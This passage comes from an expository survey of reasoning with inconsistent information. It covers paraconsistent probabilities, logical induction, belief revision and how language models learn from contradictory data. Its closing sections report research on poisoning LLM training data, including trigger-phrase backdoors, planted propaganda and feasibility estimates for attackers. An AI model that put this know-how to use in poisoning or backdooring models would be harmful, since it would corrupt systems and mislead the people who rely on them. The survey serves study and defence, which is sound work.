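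Dunn proposed four-valued probabilities in 2010, but calculated the numbers for a conjunction from the numbers for its two halves. Klein and colleagues point out that this makes all sentences independent of one another, so learning that Ada went to Northfield could never affect the credence that she is an engineer. Their own version drops the assumption. Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026), in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, extend it to six values by adding "reliably true" and "reliably false". They mark a sentence as reliable with the operator ∘, taken from the logics of formal inconsistency. A reasoner can accept the mark without knowing whether the sentence is true. For example, it can be sure that a mathematical conjecture is either true or false and not both, and that a proof would settle the matter for good.

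Keeping support for N and support for ¬N as separate numbers allows more ways to combine sources. Suppose one source gives N 0.9 and ¬N 0.1, and another gives N 0.4 and ¬N 0.6.

| Rule | Support for N | Support for ¬N | Resulting conflict or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 | None |
| Credulous: the higher figure for each | 0.9 | 0.6 | Conflict of 0.5 |
| Cautious: the lower figure for each | 0.4 | 0.1 | Uncertainty of 0.5 |
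| Optimist: higher for N, lower for ¬N | 0.9 | 0.1 | None |
| Pessimist: lower for N, higher for ¬N | 0.4 | 0.6 | None |

Klein and colleagues suggest the pessimist's rule for testing whether a new drug is safe, where a false positive is much worse than a false negative. Only averaging can be applied to every sentence at once. If one source is certain of N and the other of ¬N, taking the higher figure for each sentence gives N and ¬N a probability of 1 each and N∧¬N a probability of 0. By the third axiom, N∨¬N would then have a probability of 2.

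Suppose two independent sources would separately lead the reasoner to credences of 0.9 and 0.4. Conditioning on both gives 6/7, which none of the rules produces. An average makes more sense when the two figures are opinions on the same evidence, whereas separate pieces of evidence should reinforce or offset each other.

A reasoner may not need four values to tell ignorance from conflict. Under the counting rule, N has a credence of 0.5 both when there are no observations and when there are 50 for each university. But one more sentence that names Northfield raises the credence to 0.667 in the first case and only to 0.505 in the second, so the counts distinguish the two cases. Goertzel (2021), in *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation*, connects the two approaches by averaging four-valued truth values over many situations, which yields a strength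 and a confidence for each claim. An employer who wants to know how likely it is that Ada went to Northfield still needs a single number. The four-valued scheme is most useful earlier, when a system has to report that its sources conflict and has no basis yet for weighing them.

### Reasoners that miss some of the consequences

Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.9 in each of N, N→E and ¬E because it has not noticed that they are inconsistent. It should regard 90 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if N is true, and the same for tickets on the other two. If it buys all three tickets for $2.70, at most two can pay out, so it loses at least 70 cents whatever the truth about Ada. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and a reasoner can avoid every Dutch book only if its credences obey the laws of probability.

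That is an extremely demanding condition. One of the laws is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having worked out the digit. The laws therefore require logical omniscience, including the ability to see every hidden contradiction in a database.

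*Logical Induction* replaces this with a weaker requirement. A *deductive process* adds proven sentences to a list each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each sentence and has to buy and sell at that price. The price serves as the reasoner's credence in the sentence. A *trader* is a strategy for choosing what to buy and sell based on the prices so far.

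A trader's shares are valued each day in every world that is still plausible, meaning every world that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proven so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time exploits the market.

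For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks 50 cents a day. After that, every share is worth $1 and the trader gains 50 cents a day, so these prices violate the criterion. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If the process has proved A∨B, and A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, a trader can buy one share of each for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1 in every plausible world.

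Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process, some algorithm produces prices that meet the criterion. Their construction combines more and more traders into a single one and finds prices each day at which it has almost nothing to gain. Such prices might not exist if traders could change their orders abruptly. For example, if a sentence is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents, a trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise would make money at any price. The criterion therefore covers only traders whose orders change continuously with the prices. A trader that switches from buying to selling must then do neither at some price in between.

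Several results follow:

- The price of every sentence converges. If it kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- In the limit, the prices are coherent. They form a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the theory that the deductive process is working through.
- Prices can run ahead of proof. If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, however long the proofs are.
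- Prices come to respect logical relations between sentences before anyone knows which are true. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs for the *n*th input come to add up to about 1 by day *n*.

These guarantees concern only the long run. A reasoner could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still meet the criterion if it recovered afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and they have only poor bounds on how quickly the prices become good.

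The results also assume that the theory is consistent. Suppose the deductive process releases N on Monday and ¬N on Tuesday. From Tuesday on, no world agrees with everything released, so there are no plausible worlds in which to value anyone's shares. Only the days before Tuesday count, and no trader can make unlimited gains in a finite number of days. By definition, then, no trader exploits the market whatever the prices are, so any set of prices is acceptable, which is another form of explosion.

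Logical induction therefore solves a different problem from paraconsistent logic. It helps a reasoner that has not yet found all the consequences of consistent premises. When sources conflict, the deductive process should release "the register states N" instead of N, as in the earlier Bayesian advice.

A logical inductor can still form sensible beliefs *about* inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists such theories, the inductor learns to assign a probability near 1 to "the *n*th theory is inconsistent" by day *n*, even when the shortest proof of a contradiction is far too long to find by then. For a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, it also learns to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that no proof within any given computable length limit reaches a contradiction. It never becomes certain that no proof of any length does, because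 Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and an inductor's limiting probability stays below 1 for anything the theory cannot prove.

Garrabrant and colleagues would also like a reasoner to answer questions about impossible situations sensibly, but they leave open how well logical inductors do this. For example, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might say that some elliptic curves would not be modular, and would not say that everything follows. *Market Logic I* sketches a similar market without a particular logic built in, but does not develop it into a full algorithm.

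## Which way of revising leads to the truth when some data are false?

An agent can satisfy all the AGM postulates, which require its beliefs to be consistent, and never get closer to the truth. Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, finds it astounding that nobody had asked whether the proposed rules for rational revision are good at finding true beliefs. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) similarly objects that postulates specify what a method must do but overlook what it can do. To test whether a method finds the truth, one has to follow an agent through a long series of reports, some possibly false, and see which beliefs it settles on.

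### Revising more than once

AGM treats each change of belief separately and gives little guidance on how one change should affect the next. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates for an agent that learns q and then p.

| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| If p implies q, then (K\*q)\*p = K\*p | A later report that implies the earlier one makes it redundant |
| If p implies ¬q, then (K\*q)\*p = K\*p | A later report that contradicts the earlier one cancels it |
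| If q ∈ K\*p, then q ∈ (K\*q)\*p | If p alone would lead the agent to believe q, it also believes q after hearing q and then p |
| If ¬q ∉ K\*p, then ¬q ∉ (K\*q)\*p | If p alone would not lead the agent to reject q, hearing q first does not change that |

K must now include the agent's plausibility ranking of worlds as well as its beliefs, because two agents with the same beliefs but different rankings can react differently to the next report. Revising by q must preserve the order among the worlds where q is true and the order among those where q is false. It must also never lower a world where q is true relative to one where q is false.

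Amnesic revision satisfies AGM but fails this test. Suppose an agent believes that Ada studied at Northfield and that Ben was born in Lima. It hears "Ada did not study at Northfield, and Ben was born in Lima", and then hears that Ada did study there. The last report contradicts the one before, so the agent should believe what it would have believed after hearing the last report alone, which includes that Ben was born in Lima. But an amnesic agent keeps only the latest report, so it no longer has a view on where Ben was born.

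Three policies for repeated revision have received particular attention:

- Conditioning deletes every world that the report excludes.
- Lexicographic revision moves all the worlds that fit the report above all those that don't, and keeps the old order within each group.
- Minimal revision moves only the most plausible of the worlds that fit the report to the top, and leaves the rest of the order alone.

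### Two universities

Suppose the agent considers only three worlds possible: Ada studied only at Northfield (a), only at Westbrook (b) or at both (t). It ranks them in that order, from most to least plausible, perhaps because few people attend two universities. The agent hears alternately that she studied at Westbrook, which fits b and t, and that she studied at Northfield, which fits a and t. Every report is true, because Ada attended both. The table shows the agent's ranking after each report.

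| Report | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | a, b, t | a, b, t | a, b, t |
| Westbrook | b, t | b, t, a | b, a, t |
| Northfield | t | t, a, b | a, b, t |
| Westbrook | t | t, b, a | b, a, t |
| Northfield | t | t, a, b | a, b, t |

Conditioning and lexicographic revision both reach t after two reports and stay there. Minimal revision alternates between b and a forever. Each time the agent hears about one university, it concludes that Ada studied only there and drops what it just learned about the other.

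The Darwiche–Pearl postulates do not forbid this, because minimal revision satisfies all four. *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher) points out that the postulates even allow an agent to lose all its newly acquired information as soon as it learns something that contradicts a current belief. It proposes a further postulate, independence, to prevent this. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) also favours a narrower class of methods, under which the agent can't completely ignore the second-to-last report.

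Suppose a single false report comes first, "Ada did not study at Westbrook", which fits only a. Conditioning deletes b and t. When the agent then hears that she did study there, it has to delete a too, which leaves no worlds, and no later report can bring t back. Lexicographic revision keeps the order a, b, t after the false report because a was already on top. It then reaches t after two more reports, as before.

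### If every report is true

In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019) prove general results about the three policies. A learning problem consists of a set of worlds and a set of possible reports. Either set can be infinite, as long as one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent receives an endless stream of reports. Baltag and colleagues first assume that every report the agent receives is true and that every true report in the set eventually arrives.

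Their standard of success, identification in the limit, comes from research on how a learner could infer a grammar. The agent succeeds if, from some point on, it ranks the true world above all others. It need not know when it has reached that point. A policy can solve a problem if some initial ranking guarantees success whichever world is true, and it is *universal* if it can solve every problem that any method can solve.

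Conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal, but minimal revision is not. The example with two universities proves that minimal revision is not universal, provided the two reports in the table are the only possible ones. If Ada had studied only at Northfield, the agent would never hear anything that rules out t, so it must rank a above t from the start. For the same reason, it must rank b above t. But with t at the bottom, an agent using minimal revision never finds out that Ada attended both. Kelly (1998) had already found that learning power depends sharply on the details of the revision method. Kelly calls one weakness "inductive amnesia", in which an agent can learn to predict what comes next only by forgetting what came before.

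The two universal policies also need a suitable initial ranking. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same rankings work for both. If the ranking compares every pair of worlds, the condition is that each world has a finite set of true reports that no other world fully fits unless it ranks lower. Putting t first would violate this, because t fits every report that a does. Roughly, the agent should assume that Ada attended one university until it hears of a second.

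Some problems need a plausibility ranking with no most plausible world. Suppose the reports are upper bounds on an unknown whole number, such as "at most 9" and "at most 6". The exact bound will arrive eventually, so the agent should always guess the largest number that fits. It must therefore rank larger numbers as more plausible, which leaves no most plausible number before the first report. Suppose instead that an agent began by believing the number was 4 and kept its beliefs whenever a report agreed with them. If the answer were 6, it would never change its mind, because every upper bound on 6 is also an upper bound on 4. Baltag and colleagues use this example to prove that if there must always be a most plausible world, no policy under which agents keep their beliefs in this way is universal.

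Learning is easier when the negation of every possible report is also a possible report. Conditioning and lexicographic revision can then use any ranking that lists the worlds as first, second, third and so on. Baccini and colleagues show that even minimal revision succeeds here if there are finitely many worlds and the agent begins with all of them tied. The true world fits every report, so it never leaves the top group. Any other world leaves the group when a report excludes it, and it can't return because the true world now ranks above it and fits every later report.

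### If some reports are false

No policy can cope with arbitrary errors, since every report might be false. Baltag and colleagues therefore consider *fair* streams, which contain every possible true report and only finitely many false ones, each later followed by its negation. They prove that if the negation of every possible report is also a possible report, lexicographic revision can solve on fair streams every problem it could solve on streams without errors. Conditioning cannot, because a single false report can make it delete the true world.

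Lexicographic revision works because it orders worlds the way a dictionary orders words. It ranks them first by the latest report, breaks ties by the report before it, and so on back to the initial ranking. The false report that Ada did not study at Westbrook can therefore only break ties between worlds that agree on all later reports. Once the correction arrives, those worlds also agree about Westbrook, so the false report breaks no ties and the agent has exactly the ranking it would have had without the error.

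Minimal revision fails on fair streams even with only four worlds. Baccini and colleagues give an example, adapted here to Ada and Ben. N and L are both true, and the agent starts with all four combinations of N and L tied. It hears ¬L, ¬N, N, and then L forever, so the stream corrects both errors. After the third report, the agent believes N and ¬L. The two worlds where L is true are still tied at the bottom because no report has promoted either. When L arrives, both rise to the top together, and further reports of L never separate them. The agent is right about Ben but has no view on whether Ada studied at Northfield, although the last report about her was true. One more report of N would break the tie. With lexicographic revision, the agent ends up believing both N and L without that extra report.

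Fairness is a strong assumption about real data. If a program reads another copy of an error after reading the correction, it needs a second correction. If one web page in ten keeps denying that Ada studied at Northfield, an agent that uses lexicographic revision will keep changing its mind, because it believes the latest report however many others contradict it. A Bayesian who treats the pages as independent reports with a reliability of 0.9 would become practically certain from the same pages that she did study there.

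Part of the problem is AGM's Success postulate, which requires the agent to accept every new report. *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* (Boutilier et al., 1998) argues that this is often undesirable when observations are noisy. *Iterated Belief Revision* (Stalnaker, 2008) argues that little of substance can be said about repeated revision without representing the agent's information about its sources. That seems right when some data are false, because the order of arrival is a good guide to the truth only if corrections reliably come after errors, which depends on the sources.

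### Training as a series of revisions

Training a neural network also consists of many small changes in response to data. Aravanis models it as belief change for *binary networks*, whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output counts as 1 if it reaches a threshold and as 0 otherwise. Each combination of inputs is treated as a possible world. The network's belief set contains every sentence that is true in all the worlds for which it outputs 1. For example, a network with inputs x, y and z that outputs 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1 has the belief set Cn(x∨y∨z).

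An update to the weights can change some of these answers. Aravanis describes the change from an old belief set K₁ to a new one K₂ as a revision followed by a contraction:

K₂ = (K₁\*p)÷q

If some inputs have the answer 1 both before and after the update, the revision removes the worlds whose answer changes to 0, and the contraction adds those whose answer changes to 1. If no inputs do, the revision alone makes all the changes.

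An earlier theorem by Aravanis used amnesic revision for the first step. The new one uses lexicographic revision and moderate contraction, its counterpart for removing beliefs. To contract by q, the agent adds the most plausible worlds where q is false to those at the top, and ranks the other worlds where q is false above the remaining worlds where q is true. The theorem shows that one such pair of operations can describe an entire training run if any input that has the same answer at two points in training also has it at every point in between. Since there are only two possible answers, this means each input's answer can change at most once.

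Aravanis tested the condition on two small networks. The first learned to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs were 1. It first output 1 for all eight input combinations, which was correct for half of them. It then switched to 0 for 000, next for 001, and finally for 010 and 100, after which every output was correct. No output changed back, so the condition held. But every change was from 1 to 0, so each step only added a belief compatible with the existing ones. The network never had to give up a belief, which is the hard part of revision.

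The second network learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones using 30 images of 100 black or white pixels each, and it ended up classifying 29 of them correctly. Aravanis reports that the condition held here too. But the published results cover only the training images, while the condition applies to all 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, which are far too many to check one by one.

Even when the condition holds, the theorem describes training only in retrospect. Aravanis constructs p and q by comparing the network's answers before and after each update, so they are not the training examples. The construction would work for any sequence of answers that met the condition, whatever produced it, so the theorem doesn't show that networks recover from false data as lexicographic revision does. That guarantee is for an agent that revises by the reports it receives. Contradictory data may also break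 the condition, since a network that sees the same image labelled both 0 and 1 might switch its answer back and forth.

Schwind and colleagues have instead built a learning system based on belief change. According to Aravanis, it uses improvement operators, which revise beliefs gradually and so make the system tolerant of noise. It performed competitively with standard machine-learning methods on tasks with two possible answers. This is evidence that belief change can serve as a learning algorithm, but not that ordinary networks learn this way.

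The theory fits language models even less well. In Aravanis's model, a belief set records which inputs get the answer 1, not a set of beliefs about Ada. One could track a language model's answer to "Did Ada study at Northfield?" throughout training, but the theorem would not connect it to the model's answer about her profession. Reducing each output to 0 or 1 also hides changes in probability. If further training on documents that deny N lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer at a threshold of 0.5 would still be "yes". This looks more like improvement than lexicographic revision, which always accepts the latest report. The theorem also gives no way to predict which answer the model will learn if three documents assert N and one denies it.

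## What does a neural network learn from contradictory training data?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that 60% of the documents containing the words "Ada studied at" continue with "Northfield" and the other 40% with "Westbrook". If the model gives Northfield a probability of q and Westbrook the rest, its average loss (the penalty that training reduces) is

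loss = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.67 at q = 0.6 and 0.98 at q = 0.9, and it would be infinite for a model that was certain of Northfield. The model therefore minimizes its loss by copying the proportions in its data, which is called frequency matching, regardless of where Ada really studied.

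A model that samples from its probabilities will then answer "Northfield" 60% of the time. One that always writes the most probable token will answer "Northfield" every time, so its answers can hide a nearly even split in the data.

Frequency matching estimates what the next document will say, as does the counting rule that Hase and colleagues used as a standard. More documents in the same proportions therefore do not make the model more certain about Ada.

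Real models come fairly close to matching the proportions in their training data when nothing distinguishes the two sides. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on pairs of conflicting facts. GPT-2 XL then gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and Qwen3 4B gave both 0.37. Without a conflict, the models gave the single answer 0.60 to 0.66. The absolute number of mentions matters as well as the proportion. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, from early in pretraining onwards.

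A model might depart from the overall proportions for at least two reasons. The words before the answer may help to predict which version comes next, for example if Northfield appears in newspapers and Westbrook in forums. A model also can't memorise everything, so it may more easily learn answers that follow a rule.

### Half right, half wrong

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested the second possibility. The main corpora each contained 5,000 mathematical problems, and every problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a solution containing a mistake. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on these corpora, so the models had no earlier knowledge of mathematics.

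In one version the mistakes were random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might come out as 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, all the mistakes for each type of problem came from one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c instead of ab + ac. Errors of the second kind are coherent falsehoods, meaning false data that follow one consistent rule.

Krestnikov started from the principle of minimum description length, which favours the theory that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. A short set of rules covers all the correct answers, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. But a false rule can be as short as the true one, and on this view description length would not lead a model to favour the truth over it.

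To measure any preference, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem (12 on average) and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

The corpus contains one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, so a model that matches these frequencies would give the correct one exactly 50% of the time, however many other errors were possible.

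| Parameters | Random errors: share of the correct solution | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution wins | Coherent rule: share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, correct solutions scored nine points above the 50% expected by chance in the largest of these models. A second corpus with a different generator gave almost the same result, 59.4%. When the errors followed a coherent rule, correct solutions had no advantage at any model size. Their scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the correct ones scored between 46.7% and 49.3%.

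The low shares for small models in the second column may reflect poor arithmetic rather than a preference for errors. A model that has learned arithmetic badly gives some probability to wrong answers that weren't in its training data. On a related corpus with no errors, where the share should be 100%, the 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64.1% and the 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%. A small model could therefore have a weak preference for the truth that this measure doesn't detect. On the second corpus, the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters.

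### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the preference

Researchers usually test for such a preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the correct one is more probable. The third column of the table gives the results, which look far more impressive.

Suppose half the documents about Ada name Northfield, the correct university, and the rest name ten others equally often. A frequency-matching model gives Northfield 50% and each of the others 5%. Northfield beats each alternative in a pairwise comparison, although half of the model's probability is on wrong answers. Something similar happens in Krestnikov's corpus, even though each problem has only one error, because a model that hasn't memorised which error goes with which problem spreads its probability over several. At 86 million parameters, the model scores 37 points above chance on the pairwise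 test, but nine points above chance when measured by the correct answer's share of the total probability.

This problem undermined the first version of Krestnikov's own paper. Its central experiment used several competing false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random for each problem. With two false rules instead of one, the smallest model's pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%. Krestnikov took this as evidence that training filters out a false system more strongly when it takes longer to describe. But the correct solutions' share was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two, so the model had only split the false solutions' share between two rules.

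A cleaner experiment used a single false rule that added an offset to a product, and varied how many different offsets the rule contained. At 86 million parameters, as the number of offsets rose from 1 to 64, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one error in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all possible errors. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that coherent errors push models below chance, and that the preference exists at every model size. Compression may still explain the nine points, but neither experiment is evidence that it does.

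The simplest false rule in that second experiment, which added the same number to the first product in every problem, was the one exception to the main finding. The rule was coherent and gave a single wrong answer per problem, with solutions of equal length, yet the correct solution got 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation. The rule left the rest of each derivation correct, so the model may still have needed true arithmetic for the later steps and had to learn the false rule as an exception. In a further experiment, tying coherent errors to checks in other tasks raised the pairwise score at 86 million parameters from 51.4% to 60.5%. This fits the guess, but Krestnikov did not measure the full share in that experiment.

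### Errors that a model can predict

Random errors differ from coherent ones in several ways, so Krestnikov also varied the way wrong answers were chosen for the corpus while scoring the correct answer against the same list of possible errors. These models were larger, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and were tested on problems they had not seen. In the version that was easiest to learn, one visible digit in the problem determined which of ten offsets the false answer contained. The coherent rule, which has only one possible error per problem, serves as a comparison.

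| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers, which no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the sum of two or three digits (two smallest models only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one coherent rule | 49.3–50.7% |

The second row is the most informative. Its errors followed a fixed formula, but no model learned it, and the correct answer kept its advantage. A pattern in the errors therefore matters only if the model can learn it.

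The experiment supports the conclusion that the truth loses its advantage once a model can predict the errors, but the 43–45% in the fourth row does not establish a preference for falsehood. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the corpus would have used, the correct one got 65.1% at 474 million parameters. The missing probability was on other wrong answers, so the models' arithmetic predictions may simply have been less certain.

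The result for coherent errors also holds in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names consistently in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in only 46–49% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has just one false version. The result is unsurprising because a model trained only on this text has two equally orderly accounts of the world and no way to check either.

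### When one side outnumbers the other

If a coherent false rule appears more often than the truth, the model favours the false rule. Krestnikov's smallest models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the data was false, in 85% when 70% was false and in 90% when 80% was. These figures are percentages of problems, not probabilities. A model that matched the data's frequencies perfectly would favour the false solution in every pair once more than half the data was false, so the figures reflect the models' imprecision as well as their training data.

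Scattered errors do much less damage. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with one, two or four different random errors for each correct solution. Frequency matching would give the correct solution 50%, 33% and 20%, but it got 56%, 45% and 36%. Even in the last case, where four out of five solutions were wrong, the correct one would usually be the model's first choice. If the remaining 64% were spread evenly over the four errors, each would have only 16%. A model can benefit from this without any preference for truth, as long as people who make mistakes make different ones.

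Errors on the web are often not scattered, because people copy them, and the loss function has no term for who relied on whom.

### Style and source as clues

In real documents, unlike the examples so far, the text before an answer offers many clues about which version will follow. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, so a model can lower its loss by tracking whether a text has been accurate so far. Their one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. Training can therefore encourage a model to track truth, but the same skill helps it continue an unreliable text with more falsehoods.

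Models can also apply such clues to what they learn next. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) invented 1,000 people and gave them conflicting biographies in different styles. A newspaper-style text might give one birthplace and a novel-style text another, and each text had five versions. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 gave the newspaper's claim a higher probability in 63.9% of tests against novels and 60.7% against social media. Claims in correctly spelled texts got a higher probability than those in poorly spelled texts in 59.5% of tests. Newspapers and scientific reports tied. Krestnikov's objection to pairwise tests doesn't apply, because each style made one claim about every fact and neither claim was true.

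The preference for newspapers persisted when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just due to resemblance between the training text and the test. It also grew with model size in the one model family where Li and colleagues checked this.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that models learn which kinds of text agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, extra biographies with no named source supported one group's version nine times as often as the other's. The model then favoured that group's claims about other people, who had no extra biographies. When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference. The researchers also removed the preference for newspaper style over novels by giving both equal support, and reversed it by making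 the novels agree with the majority.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, had already found a similar effect with labels that meant nothing at all. They replaced the names of famous people with aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages:

1. The model saw definitions such as "*tag* xyz Cleopatra", where the tag was a random string, along with questions and answers about xyz. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with the other never did.
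2. The model saw new definitions with the same two tags but no questions or answers.

After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the first stage had changed how the model learned. When the tags were right only 95% of the time, the model relied more on a definition's tag than on whether the definition fitted the answers the model had seen.

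The effect was small. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, grew with model size, and depended on the name coming last in the definition. In one test, the model learned definitions with a completely new tag better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. They suggest that the first stage brings the weights to a point where learning a reliable-looking definition and learning the matching answers require similar changes. Measurements of the weight updates are consistent with this but don't establish the cause.

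More recent studies look for such preferences in finished models. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models that process both images and text have learned how credible different news outlets are. Their judgements correlate, with some errors, with those of the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check, but the study covers only eight outlets. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) measures which sources models favour when equally plausible facts conflict in the text they are given. A model may also judge a source correctly but fail to use that judgement, a distinction that *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits to the Learn2Discern benchmark. These findings don't show how much a source's reputation affected what the models learned from it during pretraining.

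### How many false documents are enough?

Somebody who wants a model to learn a falsehood can plant consistent documents in its training data, which is known as poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, every model learned to write gibberish after the phrase. 250 documents were enough even for the largest model, which saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and for which the poison was only 0.00016% of the training data.

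This is consistent with frequency matching. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the data, so gibberish followed it every time and nothing in the corpus conflicted with that pattern. The figure of 250 therefore measures how many examples a model needs to learn something new. It does not show that 250 documents could teach a model that Paris is not the capital of France.

A claim that few other texts contradict is an intermediate case. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added short exchanges that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these exchanges made up 0.001% of the training text, or roughly 520,000 tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the promoted company 63.7% of the time, up from 52.5%. Ten times as much raised the rate to 71.2%, and a further tenfold increase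 added almost nothing. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, removed most of the effect in the larger models and left only 2 or 3 percentage points at 1.3 billion parameters.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily an attacker could get such text into a corpus by posting comments on other people's websites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these gives a success rate of 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. A similarly small amount of false medical text may be enough to affect a model. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues found that replacing 0.001% of a model's training data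 with misinformation increased harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests stayed the same.

Overturning a well-known fact takes more false text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest. They varied the proportion of false texts.

| False texts about the facts | False answers afterwards |
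|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, and about 64% in the largest model |

In each case, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. The proportions still matter, but the models' earlier knowledge shifted the results towards the truth. Individual answers usually stayed the same for a long time and then flipped.

Enough repetition can overwhelm what a model learned earlier. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave eight models (the largest with 48 billion parameters) 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital. Afterwards, the models favoured the wrong capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. They had almost certainly met the right capitals far more than 1,000 times in pretraining, so a simple count of everything they had read cannot explain this result. False data carry extra weight when they come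 last, similar to how belief revision gives priority to the latest claim.

But the models did not use the false answer in every task that depended on it. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed program tries to pick a country's capital from eight cities. It asks the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital one of these four?" and picks the city that best fits the answers. Training the model on false statements instead of true ones made the program choose the wrong capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. Most of these models therefore did not believe the false statements under the earlier definition of belief as a stable disposition to answer *and reason* as if a claim were true.

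The models had not kept their old belief intact either. Google's Gemma 2 9B chose the right city 88.1% of the time after training on true statements and 61.7% after training on false ones, but less than half of that drop came from choosing the false capital planted in the training data. Inconsistent answers can produce a mistake that appears nowhere in the data. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best overall match may be Madrid.

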